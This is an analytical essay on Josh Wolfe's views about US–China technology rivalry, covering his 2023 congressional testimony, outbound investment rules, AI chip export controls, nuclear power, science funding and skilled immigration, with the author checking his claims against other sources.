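# Josh Wolfe's views on US–China technology competition and AI

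## Who Josh Wolfe is and why he sees China as a rival

Josh Wolfe is an American venture capitalist who co-founded Lux Capital and is its managing partner. The firm backs young companies built on scientific research. In testimony and interviews since 2023, he has argued that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence, semiconductors, biotechnology, nuclear power and basic science. He invests in several of these fields.

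Lux managed about $5 billion when Wolfe testified before Congress in July 2023. According to its law firm, Sidley (2026), Lux managed more than $7 billion by January 2026, when it closed a ninth fund of more than $1.5 billion. The new fund is for investments where science and technology meet national security. In a June 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, Wolfe divided the firm's investments roughly into thirds: health and biotechnology; aerospace, defence and manufacturing; and "core tech", which excludes most internet, social media and advertising companies.

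Six of Lux Capital's holdings are relevant to competition with China. Anduril makes weapons, and Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) lists Lux among its first backers. Applied Intuition works on autonomous vehicles and has contracts with the Pentagon. In January 2026, TechCrunch's *Lux Capital lands $1.5 billion for its largest fund ever* put Applied Intuition's value at $15 billion and Anduril's at $30.5 billion. Hadrian builds automated factories that make parts for aerospace and defence companies. Garfinkle (2026), in *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions*, also lists Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots. Lux Capital's website lists Sakana AI, a Japanese developer of AI models.

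Anduril and Hadrian gain directly when the Pentagon spends more, and Applied Intuition gains in part. Physical Intelligence and Sakana AI would gain less directly, if American and allied buyers turned away from Chinese suppliers. Hugging Face may have the opposite interest, because Chinese models are among those that developers download from it. Wolfe has been open about the financial motive, telling Congress that Lux invests in defence out of patriotism and also because "we think it's a great business". His argument may be right, but his firm does better if Congress believes him, so there is reason to check his factual claims against people without the same stake.

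### The 2023 hearing

The fullest record of Wolfe's views is *Commanding Heights* (2023), the transcript of a House Select Committee on the CCP hearing on 26 July 2023. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, opened by comparing American research to a bucket with holes in the bottom, into which the country pours billions of dollars a year while the CCP collects what runs out through theft, forced transfers and purchases by front companies. According to the committee's summary, *The CCP Will Use This Technology for Evil* (2023), the hearing was meant to recommend defensive measures and ensure that the United States wins the race for critical technologies. Earlier that month the committee had begun investigating American venture firms with Chinese investments, which may explain why it wanted to hear from a venture capitalist who opposed such investments.

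Wolfe testified alongside William Evanina and Lindsay Gorman. Evanina, who had directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads the government's work against foreign spying, described the party as an "existential threat". Gorman studied technology competition at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, after serving in the Biden White House. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, addressed Wolfe as "a Republican witness" while pressing him to oppose cuts to research budgets. Khanna meant that the majority had called him, but Wolfe told ChinaTalk that he had been a centre-left Democrat all his life and had voted for neither Donald Trump nor Kamala Harris in 2024.

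None of the three witnesses doubted the committee's premise. Members argued with them and with each other about remedies and budgets, so the strongest objections to Wolfe's view of China have to come from outside the hearing.

### What Wolfe thinks the party does

Wolfe sees the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the state it runs as the rival. At the hearing he praised members for separating the CCP from "Chinese Americans and Chinese people", and his business relies on that distinction. Lux employs immigrants from China and has started companies around Feng Zhang, a Chinese-born gene-editing scientist at MIT and the Broad Institute. Wolfe would like many more such people to come to the US, including defectors.

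The distinction is hard to apply. Evanina also drew it, yet when a congressman asked whether some of the Chinese staff at a planned battery-parts factory in his district were certain to spy, he answered "One hundred percent". A visa officer who accepts everything both men said still cannot tell which engineer works for the party. Wolfe conceded in 2025 that some "bad actors" enter through American universities, but he called this a separate issue, though it looks like the same one for anyone who wants to recruit widely from China.

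Wolfe told the committee that people who invested in China a decade earlier could reasonably expect technology to bring freedom and choice there, as he believes it has elsewhere. Instead, he said, the products became "tools of suppression and surveillance". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, gave the example of Intellifusion, a Chinese AI company that appeared to have an American venture firm among its investors. Intellifusion won a security award in Xinjiang, and the US government later put it on a trade blacklist for using AI to watch Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority of that region. Gorman added that Chinese surveillance systems now support autocrats in other countries. Wolfe's claim about surveillance is the best-supported part of his view, but how much it implies about Chinese technology companies in general depends on how far the party controls them, which the witnesses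 did not settle.

Wolfe also holds that the party chooses what Chinese scientists work on and takes from abroad what they lack. In his prepared remarks, which his firm, Lux Capital, reprinted in *Never Again*, he names the Thousand Talents programme, a Chinese scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad, alongside hacking and the theft of discoveries. He did not estimate the cost of the theft. Evanina put it at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, a range so wide that it gives only a rough idea of scale. Gallagher quoted only the upper figure.

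In 2025 Wolfe said that Xi Jinping had first steered money into software and then turned to space, biotechnology, rockets and defence. Wolfe used to joke that an investor would do better to follow what Xi was funding than to follow Warren Buffett. The turn towards hard science is real, but Wolfe got some of the details wrong. He dated Xi's software drive to fifteen years earlier, about 2010, but Xi took over the party only in late 2012. He also said that the party capped entrepreneurs' fortunes at $9.9 billion, though Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was worth several times that.

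Wolfe expects the party to gain influence abroad by selling things that buyers cannot easily give up. His example is nuclear power. He told the House Select Committee on the CCP that China builds reactors for about $2 billion per gigawatt, compared with $11.5 billion to $12 billion at a new plant in Georgia. China could therefore offer to build and finance a reactor for a country in Africa or South America, and the buyer would then need Chinese fuel and maintenance for decades. He extended the idea to desalination plants and control over water, but said that he was speculating about those.

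An exported plant would probably cost more than the $2 billion it costs inside China, but the gap is wide enough to allow for that. The point about "dependency" is weaker, because a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, which Wolfe would rather see these countries buy, also ties its owner to a supplier for decades. If the Chinese tie is worse, it is because of how the party at the other end behaves. A government that does not already share Wolfe's view of that party therefore has little reason to turn down the cheaper reactor.

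### Directed and undirected science

In 2023 Wolfe thought China had a fundamental weakness in how it develops technology. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked him how investment in new technology differs between the two countries. Wolfe said that American scientists experiment without a product in mind, and competitors driven by ego attack their results. The findings that survive are published, and investors who spot something they can sell start a company. In China, he said, the state decides what to develop, or steals it, and then builds it. He concluded that "the state-directed is an inferior model" and said that China was trying to copy the United States but "they don't have the culture to be able to do it".

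The verdict has some basis, because nobody knows beforehand which research will produce breakthroughs, and a planner can aim only at goals that somebody has already thought of. Wolfe told ChinaTalk, "If we knew what those breakthroughs would be, we'd fund them today." One of his examples of basic research that later became an industry is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. But this argument is about discovery, and it is much weaker for batteries, reactors or telephone networks, where the goal is already known and the contest is over who can build cheaply and at scale.

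The American side is also more directed than his sketch suggests. Gorman reminded the committee that the self-driving car industry grew out of a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that public research programmes produced the touchscreen, GPS and the internet. In other answers, Wolfe himself traced the achievements of Bell Labs, the telephone monopoly's research arm, to government pressure on the monopoly. He supported the Pentagon's new Office of Strategic Capital, which is meant to draw private money into defence technology. He also told Barr that he wants more public funding for science because markets will not pay for undirected research. He could more easily defend a narrower contrast, in which American scientists can choose more of their own questions and anyone may publicly tell them that they are wrong.

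Some evidence given at the hearing made the word "inferior" harder to defend. Gorman cited a count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, in which China led in 37 of 44 technologies, though she cautioned that no definitive accounting exists. The institute ranks countries mainly by their share of highly cited research papers, so its count is closer to a measure of research, the stage where Wolfe expects free inquiry to win, than of manufacturing or sales. Two years later, Wolfe himself told ChinaTalk that in one ranking of universities by scientific publications, Harvard came first and Chinese universities took the next nine places. He said that "we're losing the talent game".

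Wolfe can reconcile the two positions by arguing that the American model is better but Washington has stopped supporting it. He says something like this when he calls the cuts to research and the barriers to foreign students a self-inflicted wound. That explains why the American lead might shrink, but not how a state-directed system came to publish so much good science, and on this point the 2023 claim now looks too strong.

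Another objection is that Americans do invent more, but that this doesn't decide the contest. In testimony to a Senate committee in July 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that China is winning "because it isn't racing". It said that Beijing acquires foreign technology at low cost and concentrates on applying it, scaling it up and controlling supply chains, with a few targeted bets on fields that might change everything. If so, a country with a worse system for discovery could still come out ahead. Barr and Krishnamoorthi had disagreed on a related point in 2023. Barr saw waste in state planning as a sign of weakness, while Krishnamoorthi thought the party had built a system to absorb waste because it wants long-term dominance more than short-term profit.

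The claim about culture is the weakest, and it fits badly with Wolfe's distinction between the party and the people, because a culture belongs to the people, with whom he says he has no quarrel. Perhaps he meant the habits of institutions under party rule. *Notes from China, Q3 2026* (Cvitkovic, 2026) offers some direct observation relevant to either reading. After two and a half weeks of visits to universities, clinics, companies and investors, mostly in biotechnology, neurotechnology and AI, Cvitkovic found Chinese and American technology founders more like each other, in personality and motivation, than like the typical citizen of either country. He judged the two countries about equally able to turn biological research into treatments, and added that "China is clearly getting better faster".

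One traveller's impressions from a short trip are weak evidence, and some of them support Wolfe. Cvitkovic saw many near-copies of existing products, even in expensive fields such as brain implants, and thought that the United States funds a wider variety of projects. Wolfe told the committee that China moves faster in biotechnology because it lacks American ethics rules and regulators. Cvitkovic, however, found comparable ethical standards in clinical trials and attributed the speed to quicker approvals, large specialised hospitals that gather many patients in one place, and performance reviews that grade everyone involved on how fast trials run.

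### Military-civil fusion and private companies

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of removing the barriers between commercial technology and the armed forces. According to Gallagher, when a Chinese company buys, licenses or steals a foreign technology for civilian use, the policy ensures that the People's Liberation Army can have it too. If he is right, an American seller or investor can't make a deal safe by choosing a civilian partner. Wolfe told ChinaTalk that China was mandating this fusion while American opinion was turning against working with the military, and that he would not invest in Chinese companies that are part of it.

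"Part of it" leaves open whether some companies are not. Two weeks before Wolfe's appearance, at the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Risky Business* (2023) hearing, Gallagher had warned that words such as "private company" and "ownership" mean something different in China. On 26 July he asked Evanina whether any truly private company exists there. Evanina said no, adding that in a decade of intelligence work he had not seen one that the party did not own, operate or influence.

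The last of those verbs matters a good deal, because influencing a firm gives a government much less control than owning it, and most governments influence their large companies. Evanina had better evidence in Chinese laws enacted since 2017, which he said oblige companies to hand over data when the state asks. Under such a duty, any firm could be made to pass data to the army, but this doesn't show that every firm does.

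The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng reached a more qualified view in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They argued that the Chinese state has more control over private firms than its shareholdings suggest, and less over state-owned firms. On their account, Gallagher was right that the label "private" is a poor guide to state control, but it is also a mistake to assume that the party controls whatever it owns. Control varies and has to be assessed firm by firm.

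These answers lead to different policies. Gallagher immediately asked whether the United States should restrict certain technologies for all of China instead of restricting Chinese companies one at a time. If Evanina is right, a list of named companies will always miss some. But if control varies from company to company, a countrywide rule also restricts firms of no military use, and its defenders have to show that the burden of sorting them would outweigh the benefit. Wolfe was more careful than Evanina when asked a similar question, whether the telecoms company Huawei collects American patents as part of a deliberate strategy. He called it a tactic and a threat, but said he was not sure how much was deliberate and how much was the ordinary pursuit of profit and market share.

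Wolfe thinks the party turns foreign money and know-how to its own uses, so he wants to slow it by cutting off both. He told the committee that this would only delay China, which would eventually get many of the technologies anyway. The delay is useful only if the United States uses the time to move faster, through more research and more foreign talent. Wolfe also thinks the party gains influence by selling to countries that have no better offer, so he wants American companies to offer those countries better deals.

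## Investment bans, chip controls and supply chains

Wolfe is most explicit about investment. At the 2023 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, Gallagher asked him whether Chinese industries that help develop technology for the People's Liberation Army should have access to American capital and capital markets. Wolfe answered, "No. No, I don't." He likened providing it to handing somebody "the belt to tie around your neck", a play on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He was lenient towards investors who had bought stakes years earlier and could not easily sell them, but said that anyone making new investments was making "a massive mistake".

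It is unclear whether Wolfe's "No" covered all American investment in Chinese companies. Gallagher had asked about companies with links to the army, and Wolfe's remark about new investments answered that question. A few minutes later Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, credited him with rejecting American investment in Chinese companies, "period", a broader position, and Wolfe did not correct him. Wolfe's comments in 2025 fit the narrower reading. When ChinaTalk's host brought up the American investors who had just funded Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, Wolfe relayed the defence that such teams may be trying to leave China. He thought the case deserved "more study rather than just criticism".

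Wittman also asked whether Congress should use regulations or incentives to stop the money. Wolfe said that it "really starts with a sense of moral admonishment", which he thought the committee's investigation was already supplying. He did not directly endorse a law, but the Coalition for a Prosperous America, a lobby for domestic manufacturers, covered the exchange under the headline *Venture Capital CEO Tells House Committee He Agrees With Outbound Investment Restrictions*. That is a fair reading, since Wolfe wants access denied and someone would have to enforce that. He returned to the subject in a Bloomberg interview in spring 2025 at the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors and lawmakers together. According to the summary of the interview in *The US-China AI Race at the Front Lines* (Hamamoto, 2026), Wolfe's position was that the United States must not allow venture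 investment in companies involved in military-civil fusion as part of any wider deal with China.

Moral pressure alone is unlikely to be enough, because when one investor turns down a deal for reasons of conscience, another can take it. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked Wolfe whether he was the exception or the rule among investors. Wolfe replied, "I'd like to believe we're becoming the rule."

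It is uncertain how much Americans have invested in Chinese AI companies. Krishnamoorthi showed a chart in which 37 per cent of the money these companies raised between 2015 and 2022 came from deals with at least one American investor. The figure overstates American investment because it counts each deal in full, however small the American share. But Wolfe agreed with Krishnamoorthi that venture investors bring technical knowledge as well as money, and a company may find the knowledge harder to replace.

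### Outbound investment law since the hearing

Two weeks after Wolfe testified, President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese technology. The Treasury's rule under that order took effect on 2 January 2025, and *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it. The rule applies to companies in or connected to China that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. It bans nearly all covered quantum deals. In AI and semiconductors, it bans some deals and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Whether an AI deal is banned depends on what the system is for and how much computing power was used to train it.

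Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the act covers more technologies and countries, including Russia and Iran. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to implement it. They would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its purpose or size. They would also add biotechnology, defined broadly enough to include vaccines and antibody drugs. If a company is on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, the regulations would ban deals with it that now require only notification.

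The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), called the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been lenient on technology controls. The prohibitions are not yet law. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must then write a final rule.

The proposal goes beyond Wolfe's position in one respect. He objects to companies that are part of military-civil fusion, but under the proposal the Treasury would no longer determine which AI developers are part of it. This approach is closer to Evanina's view that China has no truly private companies. A team like the one at Manus, the case Wolfe wanted to study, would probably fall under the ban until it had cut its ties with China.

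The proposal also falls short of what Wolfe told Gallagher. According to Wiseman and Tang, it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American fund could therefore still buy shares in many listed Chinese technology companies, although Gallagher's question had covered capital markets too. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is know-how, because someone who buys shares on an exchange doesn't advise the company.

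### What delay can achieve

Wolfe expects investment bans and similar measures only to delay China. Another of Krishnamoorthi's charts showed a Chinese newspaper's list of 35 technologies in which foreign suppliers could choke off China. American companies led in 25 of them, and Wolfe wanted them to lead in all 35. He told Wittman that during that delay American research should keep adding to the list, so that by the time China mastered one technology, American laboratories would have produced others.

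Some simple arithmetic shows what this theory needs in order to work. The numbers are the author's, not Wolfe's. Suppose that a rival is two years behind and that denial delays it by one year. It is then three years behind. But suppose that denial also pushes the rival to build up its own industry, and that this saves it eighteen months. It ends up one and a half years behind, which is closer than if nobody had denied it anything. In general:

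new gap = old gap + delay − time the rival gains by building its own

New American discoveries would also widen the gap, but they would do so with or without denial. They are a reason to fund research, but they don't justify a measure that speeds China up more than it slows it down. If denial also reduces American companies' sales, and therefore their research funding, that would narrow the gap too.

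A ban can widen the gap at first and narrow it later, because it takes effect at once while a new industry takes years to build. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which years matter most.

At the hearing, Gorman said that the United States had nearly dominated the market for lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, in about 2018. By 2023 Chinese companies were making lidar and moving to a newer solid-state kind. She warned that controls on something China can already get round may leave gaps in the market and encourage it to leapfrog. But Krishnamoorthi had raised lidar as a technology that Washington did not control. Since China caught up without being denied the technology, the example supports acting early at least as well as it supports her warning.

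### Chip export controls

Nobody at the hearing asked Wolfe about export controls on chips, which have become the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the US relies on them because developing the most advanced AI takes very large numbers of chips, and China is poor at making them.

Wolfe told Barron's in a 2025 interview, *A Venture Capitalist on Investing in Science, China, and More*, that restricting China's access to semiconductors "is only going to mean that they'll find clever ways around ...". He thought the contest worth winning was over whose AI models the world uses. Hamamoto's summary of the Hill and Valley interview gives a milder version of his view on controls, which is that they may slow China for a time but could end up speeding the growth of its own chip industry. Wolfe did not tell Barron's whether Washington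 should keep, tighten or lift the controls.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told Wittman. In 2023 he favoured "anything that we can do to slow or thwart" China's access to technology and accepted that the effect would be temporary. By 2025 he was treating the same limitation as a reason to doubt chip controls. China can replace American money much more easily than American chips. In December 2025 Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, according to *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If the aim is delay, withholding chips makes more sense than withholding money. Wolfe's stronger opposition to investment makes more sense as a moral position: Americans should not pay for the party's weapons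 and surveillance, even if it could find the money elsewhere.

*Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, describes how the US government repeatedly reversed its policy on chip sales to China in 2025. In April the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By the end of the year the administration had decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 as well.

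The Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that this was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that sellers had asked to ship. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show how many chips arrived. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, from The Information, cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the head of the department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to speed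 up the approvals.

Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the department issued a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that serve these companies, and that takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Renting abroad is the sort of "clever way around" that Wolfe expected, but Washington can try to block it, unlike the development of China's own chip industry.

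Taken together, the policies are hard to defend. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are all approved buyers, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies, though the Pentagon added some of them only after they got their licences. The Treasury wants to stop Americans from funding companies on that list, while the Commerce Department has approved selling the chips to these four.

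FDD argues for going back to tight controls. In its testimony, FDD calls the shortage of advanced chips the main bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI, relying largely on statements by Chinese developers. A leading AI scientist at Alibaba said that, because of the shortage, a Chinese company has at most a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in AI within five years. Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

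FDD also disputes the claim that selling chips to China would make it "addicted" to them and weaken its will to make its own. It quotes the vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, who said that imports serve "to catch up better" and would not weaken China's resolve. This is also a good reply to Wolfe, because if Beijing is already doing all it can to build its own industry, denying it chips adds little to that effort. China's chip subsidies also began years before the American controls on AI chips.

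ITIF argues the opposite. In its view, designing chips costs so much that companies need large markets to pay for the next generation. Sales to China therefore fund American research and deny Chinese chipmakers the home customers they need to grow. ITIF accepts that China will not stay dependent for ever. It would ban sales to companies on the government's military and trade blacklists and make other Chinese buyers wait six or twelve months for each new chip. That ban would stop all four companies from buying American chips today, so even the argument for more trade doesn't support the recent licences.

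The evidence favours controls more than Wolfe's remark to Barron's suggests. More than three years after the main controls began, sellers were still asking to send China 3.4 million American chips, which they would probably not have done if Chinese companies had found good enough workarounds. Those approved chips may not have shipped, however, which weakens this evidence. Wolfe could still be right about the long run, and what Chinese developers have achieved with fewer chips supports his view. But FDD expects the next few years to be decisive, as the most powerful AI systems emerge. If FDD is right, a delay now is worthwhile even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

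### Taiwan

American control over advanced chips depends on Taiwan, which the CCP claims as its own. American companies design the chips, but Taiwan makes most of the best ones, mainly at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC is expanding production in Arizona, but Wolfe told ChinaTalk that the plant there is "starved of talent". Engineers learn much of the know-how by doing the work and can't easily write it down, and it remains in Taiwan.

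If he is right, money alone will not move the industry quickly, and a blockade or war would cut off American AI companies along with everyone else. Export controls may add to the danger, because China has less to lose from a halt in production if it can't buy Taiwan's best chips. Wolfe treats this mainly as a problem of people and tells the story of TSMC's founder as a lesson about immigration.

### Technological sovereignty

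Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked Wolfe at the hearing about "technological sovereignty", by which Wolfe means that American companies should not depend on a single supplier and that allied countries should choose American technology. Wolfe said that China had spent more than a decade securing raw materials, metals and rare earths, and then the assembly work that uses them. He wants to spread that supply among allies, which he admitted would take time. According to Hamamoto, Wolfe later judged spreading supply among allies more achievable in the short run than bringing production home.

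The two aims can conflict. An ally that follows the first will want several suppliers or one of its own, and it will have neither if it buys American whenever it can. For example, Wolfe's firm Lux backs Sakana AI, which he described to Barron's as Japan's "leading sovereign" AI company, and part of the appeal of a sovereign company is that its country need not rely on American ones. Wolfe could reasonably answer that depending on a friend is less dangerous than depending on the CCP, but then he would be objecting to a particular supplier, and "sovereignty" would be the wrong word for that concern.

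Dependence on Chinese materials also limits how far the United States can go in denying technology to China. Dan Newhouse, a Washington Republican, reminded the witnesses that after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted chip exports, China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. A country that depends on its rival for materials should expect this kind of response and would do well to find other suppliers before imposing new controls.

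Wolfe's main example of the contest for foreign buyers is nuclear power, and his figures were mostly sound when he gave them. He said the United States had gone from 104 reactors to 93, while China had gone from 2 to 55 and was on its way to 150. The American count was about right for 2023, and it reached 94 in 2024, when a second new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating. China had about 55 reactors, but fewer than 30 more were under construction, so 150 was a long-range plan.

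His cost figures need more correction. Vogtle's final bill was about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or nearly $16 billion a gigawatt, compared with the $12 billion he gave. Estimates for recent Chinese reactors mostly run from $2 billion to $3 billion a gigawatt, so his $2 billion was at the low end. The two errors roughly cancel out, and China's advantage is about as large as he said. That advantage also helps explain why the reactor counts matter, since a country that keeps building similar plants gets better at building them.

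The forecast about exports is weaker. By 2023 China had finished power reactors in only one foreign country, Pakistan. Russia, which Wolfe left out, was the leading exporter and already sells reactors with the long-term ties he feared from China. This makes his worry about dependence more credible, but it also means American reactor companies would face a strong competitor even if China exported no reactors.

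Wolfe cites the electric motors in humanoid robots as a weak point in American supply. TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Reflect Orbital, Basic Capital, the collapse of science funding* (2025), a written summary of a talk-show interview, reports him saying that 70 to 80 per cent of these motors come from China, that they make up roughly 60 per cent of the cost of parts, and that each robot needs at least 25. This report has no independent count to check those shares against. If they are right, and Chinese motors cost about as much as others, Chinese motors alone account for 42 to 48 per cent of the total cost of parts.

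According to the summary, 10,000 robots would need millions of motors, but at 25 motors each they would need 250,000. The error could be Wolfe's or the writer's. A new factory could meet this smaller demand more easily, which makes the dependence less alarming for now.

Wolfe also doubts that robots should look like people, and would prefer machines designed for particular jobs. Those machines would need motors too, so the dependence on China would remain. He saw American motor factories as an opportunity for investors, but they would remove only part of that dependence, because compact, powerful motors generally use rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of those too.

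## Science funding and skilled immigration

If slowing China gains the United States time, Wolfe wants the country to use it to fund more science and bring in more scientists. The two aims are connected because many of the companies he helps start begin with a particular scientist in an American laboratory.

### From public grant to private company

Wolfe described to the House Select Committee on the CCP how government-funded research leads to publications and then to new companies. He later explained the last step in more detail to ChinaTalk. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can own inventions their scientists make with federal money. Lux licenses the patent from the university, and the scientist typically gets about a quarter of the new company. The professor often stays at the university while a junior researcher leaves to join the company.

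Wolfe calls undirected research "a national asset" that investors will not fund, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a $10 million research programme eventually creates $200 million of value, spread evenly over a hundred companies and thirty years. The country does very well, but an investor who paid for the whole programme and owned one of those companies outright would get back $2 million and lose $8 million. Venture funds also typically last ten years, so much of that $2 million would come too late.

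Barr worried that public money would displace private investment. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought that more public research gives investors more to commercialise. Wolfe's theory supports Auchincloss's view, because public money can't displace private investment in research that investors would never fund. The theory applies less to research that is close to a product, which investors might have funded anyway.

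However, the argument doesn't explain why the country that pays for research should benefit most, since Chinese companies can also read published results. The way Lux works suggests an answer. It licenses patents and hires the researchers, who know things that are not in their papers. On this view, public research helps the United States most when the scientists stay there.

Khanna pressed Wolfe on the $3.8 billion that House Republicans wanted to cut from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Wolfe said that budgets are difficult, but answered, "I would not cut." He added that the money should favour young scientists. He told Barron's in 2025 that scientists are about 45 when they get their grants, and that older ones are too set in practical habits to ask why something could not work. His only evidence was his experience as an investor.

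His advice had little support among the members who had called him. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that every Republican on the committee had voted against the CHIPS and Science Act, which authorised more money for research.

### Visas and defectors

Seth Moulton, another Massachusetts Democrat, asked Wolfe how to reform immigration. Wolfe recommended "stapling a visa or a green card" to anyone who earns a serious advanced degree, on condition that the graduate stays for a period he did not specify, so that the know-how stays too. In his opening statement, he urged the United States to attract defectors and speed up "China's brain drain".

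By June 2025 he had widened the offer. He told ChinaTalk that visas should go to "anyone who wants to come here", and did not mention requiring a degree or a commitment to stay. He would also help their parents immigrate, because an authoritarian government can use relatives at home to control a scientist abroad. Admitting the parents is his best answer to the fear of spying, though it would not stop someone who arrives intending to spy.

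The duty to stay is harder to defend. A graduate living in California can still send knowledge to China, and most of those who want to build a career in America would stay without such a duty. Calling Chinese scientists defectors may also do harm. Many who settle in America are not making a political break, and the label could give Beijing a reason to punish their families.

Wolfe's model for skilled immigration is the arrival of European refugees in the mid-twentieth century, who strengthened American science, and the later arrival of Soviet émigrés. Both groups had strong reasons to leave. A Chinese scientist today may have a well-funded laboratory at home, so the United States has to offer more than refuge.

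Wolfe told Moulton that about 350,000 Chinese students were in the United States and about 350 Americans were studying in China. His figure for Americans was about right for the years just after the pandemic, though more than 11,000 a year had studied in China before it. His figure for Chinese students was out of date. The number at American universities fell from a peak of about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 290,000 in 2022–23 and about 266,000 by 2024–25.

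His figures on AI need more correction. He told ChinaTalk that 38 per cent of the American AI and computer science workforce comes from China, and that this group outpaces native-born Americans by 35 to 37 per cent. The numbers resemble those from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that counted researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. If that was his source, the Chinese lead is one percentage point among elite researchers, not the whole workforce.

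MacroPolo's other results support his worry better. American institutions employed 59 per cent of these researchers in 2019 and 42 per cent in 2022, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who come to the United States stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. A visa tied to a degree would have made little difference to them. The larger risk is that future researchers won't come. In spring 2025 the State Department paused new student visa interviews and said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, though Trump soon said he wanted Chinese students to come. New enrolments of foreign students fell by 17 per cent that autumn.

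### The Morris Chang story

Wolfe told the committee about Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, to show how much a country can lose when one person leaves. By Wolfe's account, Chang trained in America, worked at Texas Instruments for 25 years and felt he had hit a "bamboo ceiling", whether because of ethnicity, racism or "certain views". Taiwan then offered him money to build a company there, which Wolfe said could have been "Texas Semiconductor Manufacturing Corp."

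Khanna, who had met Chang, gave a different reason a few minutes later. He said Chang went to Taiwan because Texas Instruments had not wanted to do manufacturing.

Chang's account differs from both. He has said he left Texas Instruments in 1983 because the company had moved him aside and he saw no further chance of promotion. He then became president of General Instrument, an electronics company in New York. He moved to Taiwan only in 1985, when its government recruited him to run an industrial research institute, and founded TSMC two years later.

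Wolfe was right about the blocked career, but he added the ethnic explanation himself. Khanna was wrong if he meant that Texas Instruments had stopped making chips. He was closer to the truth about TSMC's business, since TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and both Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in it.

The story is a poor argument for Wolfe's visa proposal. Chang had been an American citizen since 1962, so no green card would have kept him. Taiwan offered him a job and capital, and its government provided about half the money for TSMC, much like the state-directed investment Wolfe called inferior at the same hearing. Chang was also 55 when he founded the company, so his example doesn't support betting on the young.

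### What open science gives away

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, asked Wolfe how to stop the CCP from using research that American scientists publish openly. Wolfe replied that scientists put out ideas "to be criticized and error-corrected", and that nobody should stifle this. That explains why openness is good for science, but Chinese scientists can also read the corrected results. Wolfe would need to show that secrecy would harm the United States more than openness helps China. He could probably show this for basic research, because a discovery with no known use is hard for anyone to exploit.

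Wolfe conceded more on patents, which give an inventor a monopoly for 17 or 20 years in exchange for explaining the invention. The explanation "also tells the rest of the world how you do it". He thought this deserved scrutiny but proposed no change. Evanina complained instead that China often steals an invention before the slow American patent process ends, then sells it for 30 cents on the dollar.

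The objection is strongest for research with military uses. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes an American professor who worked on Navy-funded research. It quotes a Chinese document that cites the Navy's use of the technology in lightweight materials and states an aim to "narrow the technology gap".

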